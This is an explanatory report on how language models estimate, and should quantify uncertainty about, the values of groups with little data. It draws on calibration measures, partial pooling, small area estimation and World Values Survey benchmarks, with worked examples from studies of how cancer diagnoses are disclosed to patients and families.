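# How certain AI models should be, and are, about the values of groups with little training data

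## What does it mean to be uncertain about what a group values?

Survey researchers use language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to predict how a population will answer a questionnaire. AI assistants also rely on estimates of what the people affected want when they choose defaults, word messages and give advice. These estimates draw on a great deal of text and survey data when the population is large and heavily polled. A sound estimator would be less certain about a low-data group, meaning a population for which the training text, the survey record or both contain little information. To check whether language models are in fact less certain about such groups, we need to separate several meanings of "uncertain" that are easy to confuse.

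Suppose a cancer clinic in northern Sri Lanka sets up an AI assistant to handle its communication. The assistant needs a default for whether to tell the patient or the family about a diagnosis first. Most of the patients speak Tamil. Tamil is not a rare language, but suppose the training text contains almost nothing about how Tamil speakers in this region feel about this question, except a few remarks that families there like to keep a diagnosis from the patient. The obvious default is then to tell the family first.

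Rajasooriyar, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Breaking Bad News in Ethnic Settings*, interviewed 20 patients and 20 relatives at a teaching hospital in the region. Hiding the diagnosis was common practice, usually at the family's instruction. But 19 of the 20 patients wanted staff to tell them directly, and only 9 of the 20 relatives agreed. Following the custom by default would therefore have gone against the wishes of nearly every patient in the study. The interviews show that patients' wishes can differ from custom, but they don't establish that 95% of patients in the region want to be told. The researchers chose the 40 interviewees deliberately, partly to hear opposing views, and left out patients whose cancer had spread.

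### A distribution of answers

In this report, a group's values are the distribution of answers its members give, or would give, to a question about what they value. For a question with K answer options, this distribution is a list of K shares that add up to 1. This definition leaves out how strongly people hold a view and who ought to have the final say, but it lets anyone check an estimate of a group's values by comparing it with the answers of enough members.

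The distribution of a group's answers depends on the question as much as on the group. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a 2026 Saudi study, found that 90.5% of participants preferred straightforward disclosure of a cancer diagnosis, but only 36.3% of patients and 6.7% of clinicians supported disclosing a bad prognosis. "What do Saudis think about telling patients the truth?" therefore has no single answer, and an assistant may learn one of these figures without learning the others.

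### Disagreement, ignorance and the single person

Spread of opinion is how much the members of a group disagree with one another. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) surveyed 200 people aged 65 and over in each of four American ethnic groups. It found that 47% of the Korean Americans thought a patient should be told about a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, compared with 65% of the Mexican Americans, 87% of the European Americans and 88% of the African Americans. Older Korean Americans were split almost evenly. More interviews would measure that split more precisely but would not remove it, because the people themselves disagree.

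Estimation uncertainty is how unsure the estimator is about the distribution of opinion, regardless of how widely opinions vary. It shrinks with more data. The survey article *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English and then used in a language with little text, where more text in that language would reduce this kind of uncertainty.

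Someone can know exactly how a group's answers are distributed and still not know what the next member will answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which no amount of extra data lets a model predict better than 50% of the time. With a person, unlike a coin, one can learn more. In the Sri Lankan study, knowing whether the speaker was the patient or the relative changed the odds a great deal. Asking the person removes the remaining uncertainty about their answer, but it barely improves the estimate of the group.

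Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into "aleatoric", which comes from randomness in the thing itself, and "epistemic", which comes from lack of knowledge. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls that split too crude for language models. The criticism seems fair for group values, because a method that predicts individuals better can predict the population worse. Suppose a group divides 60/40 in favour of telling the patient. A simulator that answers "tell" for every member is right about 60% of individuals but portrays the group as unanimous. A simulator that answers "tell" at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This conflict also occurs in real simulations. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen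 the fit to the distribution of answers.

The most important distinction is between disagreement within a group and ignorance about what its members think. Suppose two estimates both put the share of members who would say "tell the patient" at 60%. One rests on 3,000 interviews with randomly chosen members, which puts the true share between about 58% and 62%. The other is a guess, and the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, roughly the range that ten random interviews would support. Both give the same forecast for the next member asked, but if ten more people answer and only two say "tell the patient", the guess should drop to around 40%, while the survey figure should hardly move. The clinic can also safely base a default on the survey figure, in the sense that it knows which side the majority is on, which it wouldn't know from the guess.

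### Reading confidence from a model

A confidence signal is a number that researchers read as a model's confidence. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of African languages, uses all three common signals. Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. For confidence stated in words, they prompt the model for an answer and a percentage. For agreement, they ask the model the same question several times with some randomness switched on, ten times in Grimbly's case, and count how often it gives the most common answer. Not every company gives the access needed to read token probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek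 and xAI as providers that return them.

When a question is about a group, each signal of a model's uncertainty can be read in two ways. If a model puts 0.6 on "tell the patient", the number could be its estimate of the share of members who hold this view, or its confidence that most members hold it. Studies of group opinion mostly use the first reading, and studies of factual questions mostly use the second. A number that is useful under one reading may be useless under the other.

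The signals can also conflict. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and compared the token probabilities with percentages that the models wrote out. On 37% of questions, the two methods gave the highest probability to different answers. The token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options far more than the human answers were, while the written percentages were spread somewhat more evenly than the human answers. Repeated sampling also concentrates on too few options. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that, in American opinion polling, repeated simulated answers mostly return the single most probable response, often with little or no variation, and that requesting the whole distribution at once works better.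 A model may therefore give the same answer ten times even when the group is deeply divided.

A flat answer, with similar percentages for every option, can mislead just as easily. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages written by OLMo, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. The prompt in this test did not name a country, so every country was compared with the same set of percentages. Mongolia ranked high because its people's answers are spread almost evenly over the options. One would expect a model with no information to spread its percentages in a similar way, so its guess can resemble the answers of a divided public.

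Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give this problem a mathematical form. Write p\* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's. The model's expected loss on a randomly drawn answer then splits into two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

H, the entropy of the true distribution, measures the spread of opinion. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero only when they match. For a group that divides 60/40, H is 0.67 (in natural logarithms). A model that predicts 60/40 adds nothing to that, while one that predicts 90/10 adds 0.31. KL is the model's error, and a useful signal of estimation uncertainty would be high where this error is likely to be large.

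Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can do this reliably. For any p the model gives, the true distribution might be exactly p, in which case the error is zero, or everyone might choose the option p rates least likely. With K options, that option has probability at most 1/K under p, so the error is at least log K. Since p is the same in both cases, no function of p can distinguish them.

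When a question has one right answer, a spread-out prediction must be a poor one, so the difficulty mostly disappears. That is probably why confidence signals built this way look good in the usual tests. Across six models, Tomov and colleagues checked how often a signal based on the variety of sampled answers correctly identified which of two questions had the larger error, where chance is 50%. It did so 73–91% of the time on trivia questions with a single answer, and 52–59% of the time on one set of questions with several valid answers. These were still factual questions, with "true" distributions counted from Wikipedia, so the percentages do not carry over to surveys of values, though the proof does. However, the proof covers only what one can compute from a single distribution, so it does not rule out an estimator that also gives a range for each share.

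### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

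A perfect ECE is 0, but Grimbly points out that a model can score near 0 even if its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time could state 30% confidence on every question.

That model lacks ranking, which means having higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Ranking is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The model that always states 30% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

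A model can also rank its answers well but be badly calibrated. If it gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, it has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is far too confident in its wrong answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder form of this in real models, which had strong ranking but high calibration error. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling can correct the confidence levels without changing their order but cannot create an order that is missing.

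When a model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, having it hold back when unsure also discards many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put typical AUROC on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. These scores also depend on how confidence is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after a prompt that requested a guess and a probability, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so which signal scores higher can depend on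 the text placed before the answer, a choice many readers would never notice.

Both measures need a rule for what counts as "right", and the natural rule, that the majority's answer is right, works badly for divided groups. If a group is split 60/40, an estimator that gives the majority answer with 60% confidence is right every time, so it is scored as underconfident by 40 points. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a data set in which 100 people had labelled each item. A predictor that reported the human distribution had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for an ordinary trained classifier. They propose comparing the predicted and human distributions for each item. Another fix is to count an answer as right when it matches that of a randomly chosen member, which makes 60% the correct confidence for a 60/40 group.

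Neither repair measures estimation uncertainty, which requires intervals. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. If an estimator gives 90% intervals for the share of each group that wants patients told, about nine in ten should contain the real share. An estimator can be calibrated and still have no coverage. If the real share is 30% in one group and 90% in another of equal size, an estimator that reports "60%, give or take 2 points" for both is perfectly calibrated over randomly chosen members of the two groups together, because 60% of them want patients told. But its coverage is zero, because neither group's real share is in the interval. High coverage can also be uninformative, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value. Average coverage can hide failures too. If an estimator's 90% intervals always contain the true value for 90 well-studied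 groups and never do for 10 low-data groups, its overall coverage is the promised 90%, even though it is wrong about all the low-data groups, where the intervals matter most.

### The same gap in reward models

The conflation of disagreement and ignorance also gets into training. Developers commonly train a reward model on human choices between pairs of responses, and then use its scores to steer the language model towards what people prefer. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′:

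$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A score difference of 0.4 gives a probability of 60%. The same probability could reflect a thousand annotators who split 60/40, or a weak guess about a kind of question on which no annotator ever gave an opinion.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that Bradley–Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking the score difference. A model could instead give each response a variance as well as an average score, but choices between pairs cannot determine the variance, because doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper's solution is to add two coarse labels per response, indicating whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. This recovers the spread of opinion but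 does not show how little data the estimate is based on.

*RewardUQ* (2026) deals with that second problem by putting an upper and a lower bound on each score. If two responses score 1.0 and 0.6, each give or take 0.5, the estimated preference probability is still 60%, but the true value could be anywhere from 35% to 80%. The study compared four ways of producing such bounds, including ensembles of several models and a Bayesian method, and none was consistently best. It tested them on pairs with one accepted winner, so we don't yet know how the bounds behave for a group whose preferences are missing from the data.

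### Why some groups are missing

Language is the most obvious reason. Africa has more than two thousand languages, about a third of the world's, and most have few resources for language technology. The 16 African languages that Grimbly studied have little usable web text, and models' confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct in those languages than in English.

Plenty of text about a group can still be a poor record of its views if outsiders wrote it or if it covers only some members. A Stanford University web page on health care for Korean patients, *Delivery of Care*, states that Koreans often believe "only the family, and not the patient, should be told" of a terminal diagnosis. Yet 47% of older Korean Americans wanted patients to hear a cancer diagnosis. "Often" is defensible, but it gives neither a reader nor a model trained on many such sentences much reason to expect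 a near-even split. *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness* found that most of a small New York sample of older Korean immigrants agreed that doctors should tell patients they have cancer. Other sources are one-sided because they include only some of the people involved. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, a 2026 study from China, draws on interviews with 41 relatives, so it is a good source on how families manage the news but a poor one on what patients want.

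Surveys could correct all this, but many groups have never been surveyed. The Sri Lankan interviews took place in Tamil, but they were translated for the medical literature, and an Australian researcher helped code them. Rajasooriyar and colleagues doubt that Tamils who have lived abroad for years still hold the same attitudes, and they call for similar studies in Canada, Europe and Australia. Anyone estimating a group's values without such studies has to borrow data from groups that seem similar. Statisticians do this in a disciplined way through partial pooling, but borrowing adds uncertainty about how similar the groups really are.

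## How uncertain should an estimate be when there is little data on a group?

An estimate for a group with little data can draw on the few answers its members have given and on what researchers know about other groups. Partial pooling combines the two in a weighted average and also gives the uncertainty of the result. Language models do not run this calculation, but anyone who knows roughly what information went into an estimate can use partial pooling to work out how uncertain the estimate should be.

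Take a yes/no question that researchers have put to many groups. The share who agree averages μ across groups and varies between them with a standard deviation of τ. Before anyone in a new group has answered, the best estimate for that group is μ, with an uncertainty of τ. Now n randomly chosen members answer. Their average misses the group's true share by a sampling error with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the spread of single answers. The best way to combine two independent pieces of information about the same number is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The group's own average has a precision of n/σ² and the overall mean has a precision of 1/τ², so the weight on the group's own data is

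$$w = \frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group mean} + (1-w) \times \text{overall mean}$$

Precisions add up, so the remaining variance is one divided by their sum:

$$\text{remaining variance} = \frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = (1-w)\,\tau^2$$

Suppose the overall mean is 50% agreement, τ is 15 points and σ is 50 points, which is the spread of yes/no answers in an evenly divided group. Then σ²/τ² is about 11, so knowledge of the other groups counts for as much as 11 interviews. If 80% of the people interviewed in the new group agree, the formula gives these results:

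| Answers from the group | Weight on them | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 15 points | 21–79% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 64% | 10.9 points | 43–86% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 77% | 4.7 points | 68–86% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 80% | 1.6 points | 77–83% |

The less data there is on a group, the closer the estimate should be to the average and the wider its interval should be. An estimator that gives "about 50%" for every unfamiliar group is giving the best available number. But if it uses the interval of a 1,000-person survey, about 3 points either way, that interval will contain the true share for only about 16% of groups.

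A model can rightly be confident about an unfamiliar group on questions where all groups give similar answers. If the standard deviation between groups were only 5 points, an estimate for a group nobody had interviewed would be about as precise as a survey of 100 people. The model should have low confidence where groups differ a lot and there is little evidence about this group's answers.

### Where the average and the spread come from

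Survey statisticians have used this method, which they call small area estimation, for decades. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain that governments want figures for each county, but a survey that is accurate for a whole state has too few respondents in each one. The "areas" can also be categories of people, such as an age group within one ethnicity. Economists use the same weighted average to compare schools and hospitals. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, show that it has the smallest expected squared error of any linear function of the group's own mean, even if neither the errors nor the groups' true means follow a bell curve.

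The overall mean is easy to estimate, but τ takes more care. Sample averages vary partly because the groups differ and partly by chance, so they vary more than the true averages do. The standard correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the sample averages. Hull and Kolesár apply this to elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. The schools' estimated effects on test scores had a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the spread of student scores. After the correction, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.109.

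*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) describes a well-known test of the method, which used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The James–Stein estimator, a version of partial pooling, moved each player's average about four-fifths of the way to the overall average. Its total squared error was 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the raw averages, and it was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) states the theorem behind this result. With four or more independent, normally distributed estimates of equal variance, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are.

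The table above treats μ and τ as known, which makes its intervals slightly too narrow. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) discusses a doctor who tells expectant parents that a third of twins are identical. We would trust that figure much less if it came from three earlier pairs of twins. Datta and Ghosh give a formula for the extra uncertainty when every group has the same number of answers. With ten answers from each of 100 groups, the standard deviation in the example rises only from 10.9 to 11.1 points. With ten groups it rises to 12.6, so an estimator that ignores this uncertainty will be overconfident when there are few comparison groups. Fully Bayesian versions of the method treat μ and τ as uncertain, and *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports that their intervals are generally better calibrated. Statisticians can also apply the same kind of averaging to the width of the interval,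 for instance by moving a small group's threshold in conformal prediction towards the overall one.

### Why more text need not mean more knowledge

The formula assumes that the n answers come from a random sample, and text about a group is nothing like one. Suppose everything written about a group leans in some direction by an unknown amount, and that this bias has a standard deviation of β. More text reduces the sampling error σ²/n but leaves β² as it was. With unlimited text, the remaining variance is

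$$\frac{\tau^2\beta^2}{\tau^2+\beta^2}$$

If τ is 15 points and β is 10, the remaining standard deviation is 8.3 points. A random sample of 25 people would leave the same standard deviation (σ²/β² = 25), so this unlimited text has an effective sample size of 25. An estimator that treated a million such remarks as a million interviews would report a standard deviation of 0.05 points, which is more than 150 times too small.

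A bias of 10 points can arise without anyone intending it. If a group is split 50/50 on a question, but people with one view are one and a half times as likely to write about it, the text will lean 60/40, however much of it there is.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, works out in general how little a large unrepresentative sample can be worth. The error of a sample average is exactly

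$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here f is the fraction of the population that is in the data, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and holding the view in question. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ makes estimates much less accurate. Using a large online survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

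A correlation (ρ) of −0.005 between voting for Trump and responding means that the response rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower among Trump voters than among everyone else. When only 1% of people respond, that difference makes a tied race look like 47.5 to 52.5. Someone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point, when the right figure is about 5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Even data on half of a population can give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random answers if the average correlation is 0.05.

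One cannot estimate ρ from the data set itself, because everyone in it responded. Estimating it requires the true answer from another source, such as the election result Meng used. The formula also assumes that each recorded answer is accurate. That assumption fails for text in which outsiders describe what a group believes, so the formula, if anything, understates the error in such text.

*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether many biased sources can together make up for the bias of each in medical and social research, where one might combine a small experiment with many larger but possibly biased studies. If researchers know nothing about the biases, the biased studies add nothing, however many there are, but more studies do help if the biases average out to zero across studies. In the example above, four sources with independent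 10-point biases would reduce the remaining standard deviation to 4.7 points, while four sources that repeat the same outsider's impression would leave it at 8.3.

In the paper's worst case, which is common, researchers allow for an unknown average bias and try to estimate it from the same studies. Their estimate is then no better than one from the experiment alone, yet the uncertainty they calculate shrinks with every study they add. Calibrating on cases where the truth is known does work. For group values, this would mean measuring how far text-based estimates miss for groups with both plenty of text and a good survey, then using those errors to set β. The weak point is the assumption that text about unsurveyed groups is biased in similar ways to text about surveyed ones. I expect text about unsurveyed groups to be more biased, since fewer members of those groups wrote any of it, but only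 surveys can settle that.

### How far apart the estimates should be

Pooled estimates vary less from group to group than the groups really do, and there is an exact rule for how much less. Let s be any signal about a group, such as the share a language model gives, and let r be its correlation with the true share across groups. The best linear prediction from s is

$$\text{prediction} = \mu + r\,\frac{\tau}{\sigma_s}\,(s - \bar{s})$$

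where s̄ and σₛ are the average and standard deviation of the signal. Since s − s̄ has a standard deviation of σₛ, the predictions have a standard deviation of rτ. The best linear predictions therefore vary across groups by r times the true variation. The variance of what they miss is (1 − r²)τ², and the two variances add up to τ². Whatever variation disappears from the estimates should reappear as uncertainty.

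In the example with ten answers per group, the raw averages vary by 21.8 points, more than the true 15, because they include sampling error. For partial pooling r² equals w, so r is 0.69 and the pooled estimates vary by 10.3 points. The remaining uncertainty is 10.9 points, and 10.3² + 10.9² gives 15². For Hull and Kolesár's elementary schools, the raw estimates also vary most (0.121), followed by the estimated true values (0.109) and the pooled estimates (0.097).

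The compression ratio is the variation between groups in a model's estimates divided by the variation between groups in the survey. Ideally, it equals the correlation between the estimates and the truth. A ratio below 1 is therefore not a fault in itself, and a result like that of *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which covers 90 societies, has to be read alongside the correlation. If the correlation is 0.6, a ratio of 0.6 is ideal, and a ratio of 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences between groups. If the correlation is 0.9, a ratio of 0.6 means that the model understates differences it has the information to predict. Sampling noise in the survey lowers the measured ratio and the measured correlation by the same factor, so they can still be compared.

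The rule applies when the goal is the most accurate estimate for each group. Pooled estimates understate how much groups differ. To measure those differences, Hull and Kolesár advise reporting the estimate of τ instead.

### Which groups to pool with

So far I have taken the set of comparison groups as given. In practice someone has to choose it, and I think this is the hardest and most important choice in the method.

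In the earlier example, where eight of ten respondents agree, the estimate depends on which other groups they are pooled with. If they are pooled with groups worldwide, where agreement averages 50% and varies by 15 points, the estimate is 64%. If they are instead pooled with societies in the same region, and agreement there averages 30% and varies by 10 points, the estimate falls to 44%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The regional estimate puts agreement below half, and its interval is narrower.

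The group's answers can help show which set to use. If the regional set were right, 80% agreement in a sample of ten would be 2.7 standard deviations from the expected result, compared with 1.4 for the worldwide set, which is a reason to doubt the regional set. Without any answers from the group, this check is impossible, and the estimate depends entirely on the choice of set. It would be 30% with the regional set and 50% with the worldwide set. If both sets seem equally plausible, the estimate should be 40% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is larger than either set would give alone.

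Efron uses brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations, to show how much results can depend on this choice. Analyzing all locations together gave 198 significant differences. Analyzing the front and back halves separately gave 281 in the front and none in the back. The split into halves was arbitrary, and Efron leaves open which analysis is right.

Statisticians can avoid choosing a single set by pooling towards a prediction instead of an average. They fit a regression on characteristics such as income or religion, use its prediction for the group in place of μ, and let τ stand for the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. This is the usual approach in small area estimation, and if a group has no answers, only the regression can move its estimate away from the overall mean. The regression helps only as far as the characteristics predict the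 answers. In the Charlotte schools, adding eight measures of popularity, student intake and precision reduced the squared error by just 4.5%.

Pollsters use a related method called multilevel regression with poststratification. They model individual answers from traits such as age and education, with partial pooling across areas, and then weight the predictions for each type of person by how many such people live in the area. According to *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021), the pooling deals with small samples and the weighting corrects for unrepresentative ones. But if an unmeasured trait affects people's answers and is also tied to hidden differences between areas, the method pools dissimilar areas and the estimates are biased. The weights also require population counts, which may not exist for a small ethnic or religious group.

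Another option is to pool data mainly from neighbouring areas. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) compares this with pooling across all areas, using data on lip cancer in Scottish districts. Pooling with neighbours predicted left-out districts best, because rates there change gradually across the map. But it also smoothed over a few districts with exceptionally high or low rates, which pooling across all areas picked out. Values may vary less gradually with geography. The Sri Lankan patients in the previous section differed sharply from their own relatives, so for a question about disclosure, cancer patients elsewhere might be a better comparison than healthy people nearby.

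### Does pooling erase distinctive groups?

Partial pooling will make a group with unusual values and little data look ordinary. Efron calls this the "Clemente problem", after Roberto Clemente, the best hitter among the 18 baseball players. Partial pooling lowered his estimate from his early average of .400 to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season, so his early average was a slightly better prediction.

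Hull and Kolesár calculate that pooling increases a group's expected squared error only if its true value is more than √(2 + σ²/(nτ²)) between-group standard deviations from the mean. In the running example with ten answers, that is 26 points, which means a true share below about 24% or above about 76%. If groups follow a bell curve, about 8% of them are that far from the mean. The losses are also smaller than the gains. Without pooling, the typical error is 15.8 points. Pooling raises it to 17.5 for a group with a true share of 80% but cuts it to 7.5 for a group at the average.

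Raw estimates are also unfair, because they make groups with few respondents look more extreme than they are. Such groups would fill both the top and the bottom of any ranking. Pooling has little effect once a group has enough data, so a group at 80% with 1,000 answers gets an estimate of 80%. With less data, the interval should show that the group may be unusual. A group with no answers gets an estimate of 50%, with an interval from 21% to 79%. Much of the harm from pooling comes from reporting the estimate without its interval.

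Statisticians can also limit how far pooling moves an estimate. Efron and Morris capped the adjustment, which brought Clemente's prediction to .351, almost exactly right. But the cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and later hit .316, because his poor start was mostly bad luck. Bhadra and Polson use a "horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most areas lie close to the prediction and a few may lie very far from it. It barely adjusts an area when there is strong evidence that the area is exceptional. Ten answers are rarely strong evidence, so neither method can replace more interviews for groups with little data.

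The objection is strongest if the groups with the least data are also the most unusual. The usual guarantee that pooling improves accuracy on average holds if outliers are measured no less precisely than other groups. Hull and Kolesár found that this condition failed for Charlotte's middle schools, where those with the lowest results also had the noisiest estimates. Something similar could easily be true of values, since remoteness, poverty or distrust of outsiders can both keep a group out of surveys and shape what its members want.

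The remedy is to let μ and τ depend on how much data a group has. Suppose τ is 25 points for low-data groups instead of 15. For the group with ten respondents and 80% agreement, the estimate is then 71% instead of 64%, and its standard deviation rises from 10.9 to 13.4 points. With no respondents, the standard deviation rises from 15 to 25 points. Finding out which value of τ is right requires surveying at least some of the groups that surveys usually miss.

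## Which surveys can test a model's picture of a group, and whom do they leave out?

Checking an estimate of a group's values requires real answers from its members. Most tests of language models take those answers from large international surveys, especially the World Values Survey, which has run in nearly 100 countries since 1981. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), each country surveys a random sample of adults once per wave, using largely the same questionnaire. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) counts 94,728 participants in the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 64 to 66 countries and territories, depending on the data release.

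### From questionnaire to benchmark

To turn a survey into a benchmark, researchers choose questions, get a model's distribution of answers for some population, and measure its distance from the human distribution. Their choices along the way affect the result.

Some survey questions make little sense for a model, such as those about the respondent's income or health. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) drops these and makes others less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". These changes reduce refusals, but the reworded questions differ slightly from the ones people answered. Researchers also commonly delete "don't know" responses and refusals from the human data, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does, so the benchmark no longer shows how many people had no view or declined to give one.

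If the prompt doesn't name a population, as in the test that ranked Mongolia second, the result shows only whom the model resembles. To test the model's picture of Mongolians, researchers have to mention them in the prompt.

Results also depend on how researchers read the model's distribution of answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with percentages that the model writes out. For every chat model in the comparison, the written percentages were closer to the human answers, and the token probabilities were often worse than giving each option an equal share.

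Several distance measures are in use. Write P for the human distribution over K options and Q for the model's. Total variation distance is the share of answers one would have to change to turn Q into P, and mean absolute error is the average gap per option:

$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i| \qquad\qquad MAE = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section:

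$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 to 1, so 1 − JSD works as a similarity score. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. Wasserstein distance does, by multiplying each share of responses that has to move by the number of steps it moves. Dividing by K − 1, where K is the number of options, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

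Suppose 40% of a group call something "very important", 30% "rather important", 20% "not very important" and 10% "not at all important". Model A predicts 20/50/20/10, which moves 20 points from "very" to "rather". Model B predicts 20/30/20/30, which moves the same 20 points to "not at all". A third prediction uses no information about the group and gives each option 25%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Equal shares |
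|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 − scaled Wasserstein distance | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Model A's similarity is 0.96 or 0.79, depending on whether one takes a square root, and only the last measure clearly separates it from Model B. The third column is more worrying because it shows that an answer with no information about the group can score as high as 0.96. A similarity score therefore means little without the score of such an answer on the same questions.

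### GlobalOpinionQA, the World Values Survey and SimBench

GlobalOpinionQA, an early benchmark of this kind, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The surveys had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 respondents per country. They tested a single model from Anthropic, using its token probabilities as its answers. Each country's score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and that country's, averaged over questions.

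When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also put far too much probability on a single answer. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

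Naming a country moved the model's answers towards that country's survey answers, and sometimes past them. For a Russian respondent, the model put 73.9% on sex between unmarried adults being morally unacceptable and 0.5% on it being acceptable. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. The model was wrong about which view was more common, and more certain than the split in opinion justified. Durmus and colleagues suggest that it may have had too little text about some countries to learn more than superficial associations.

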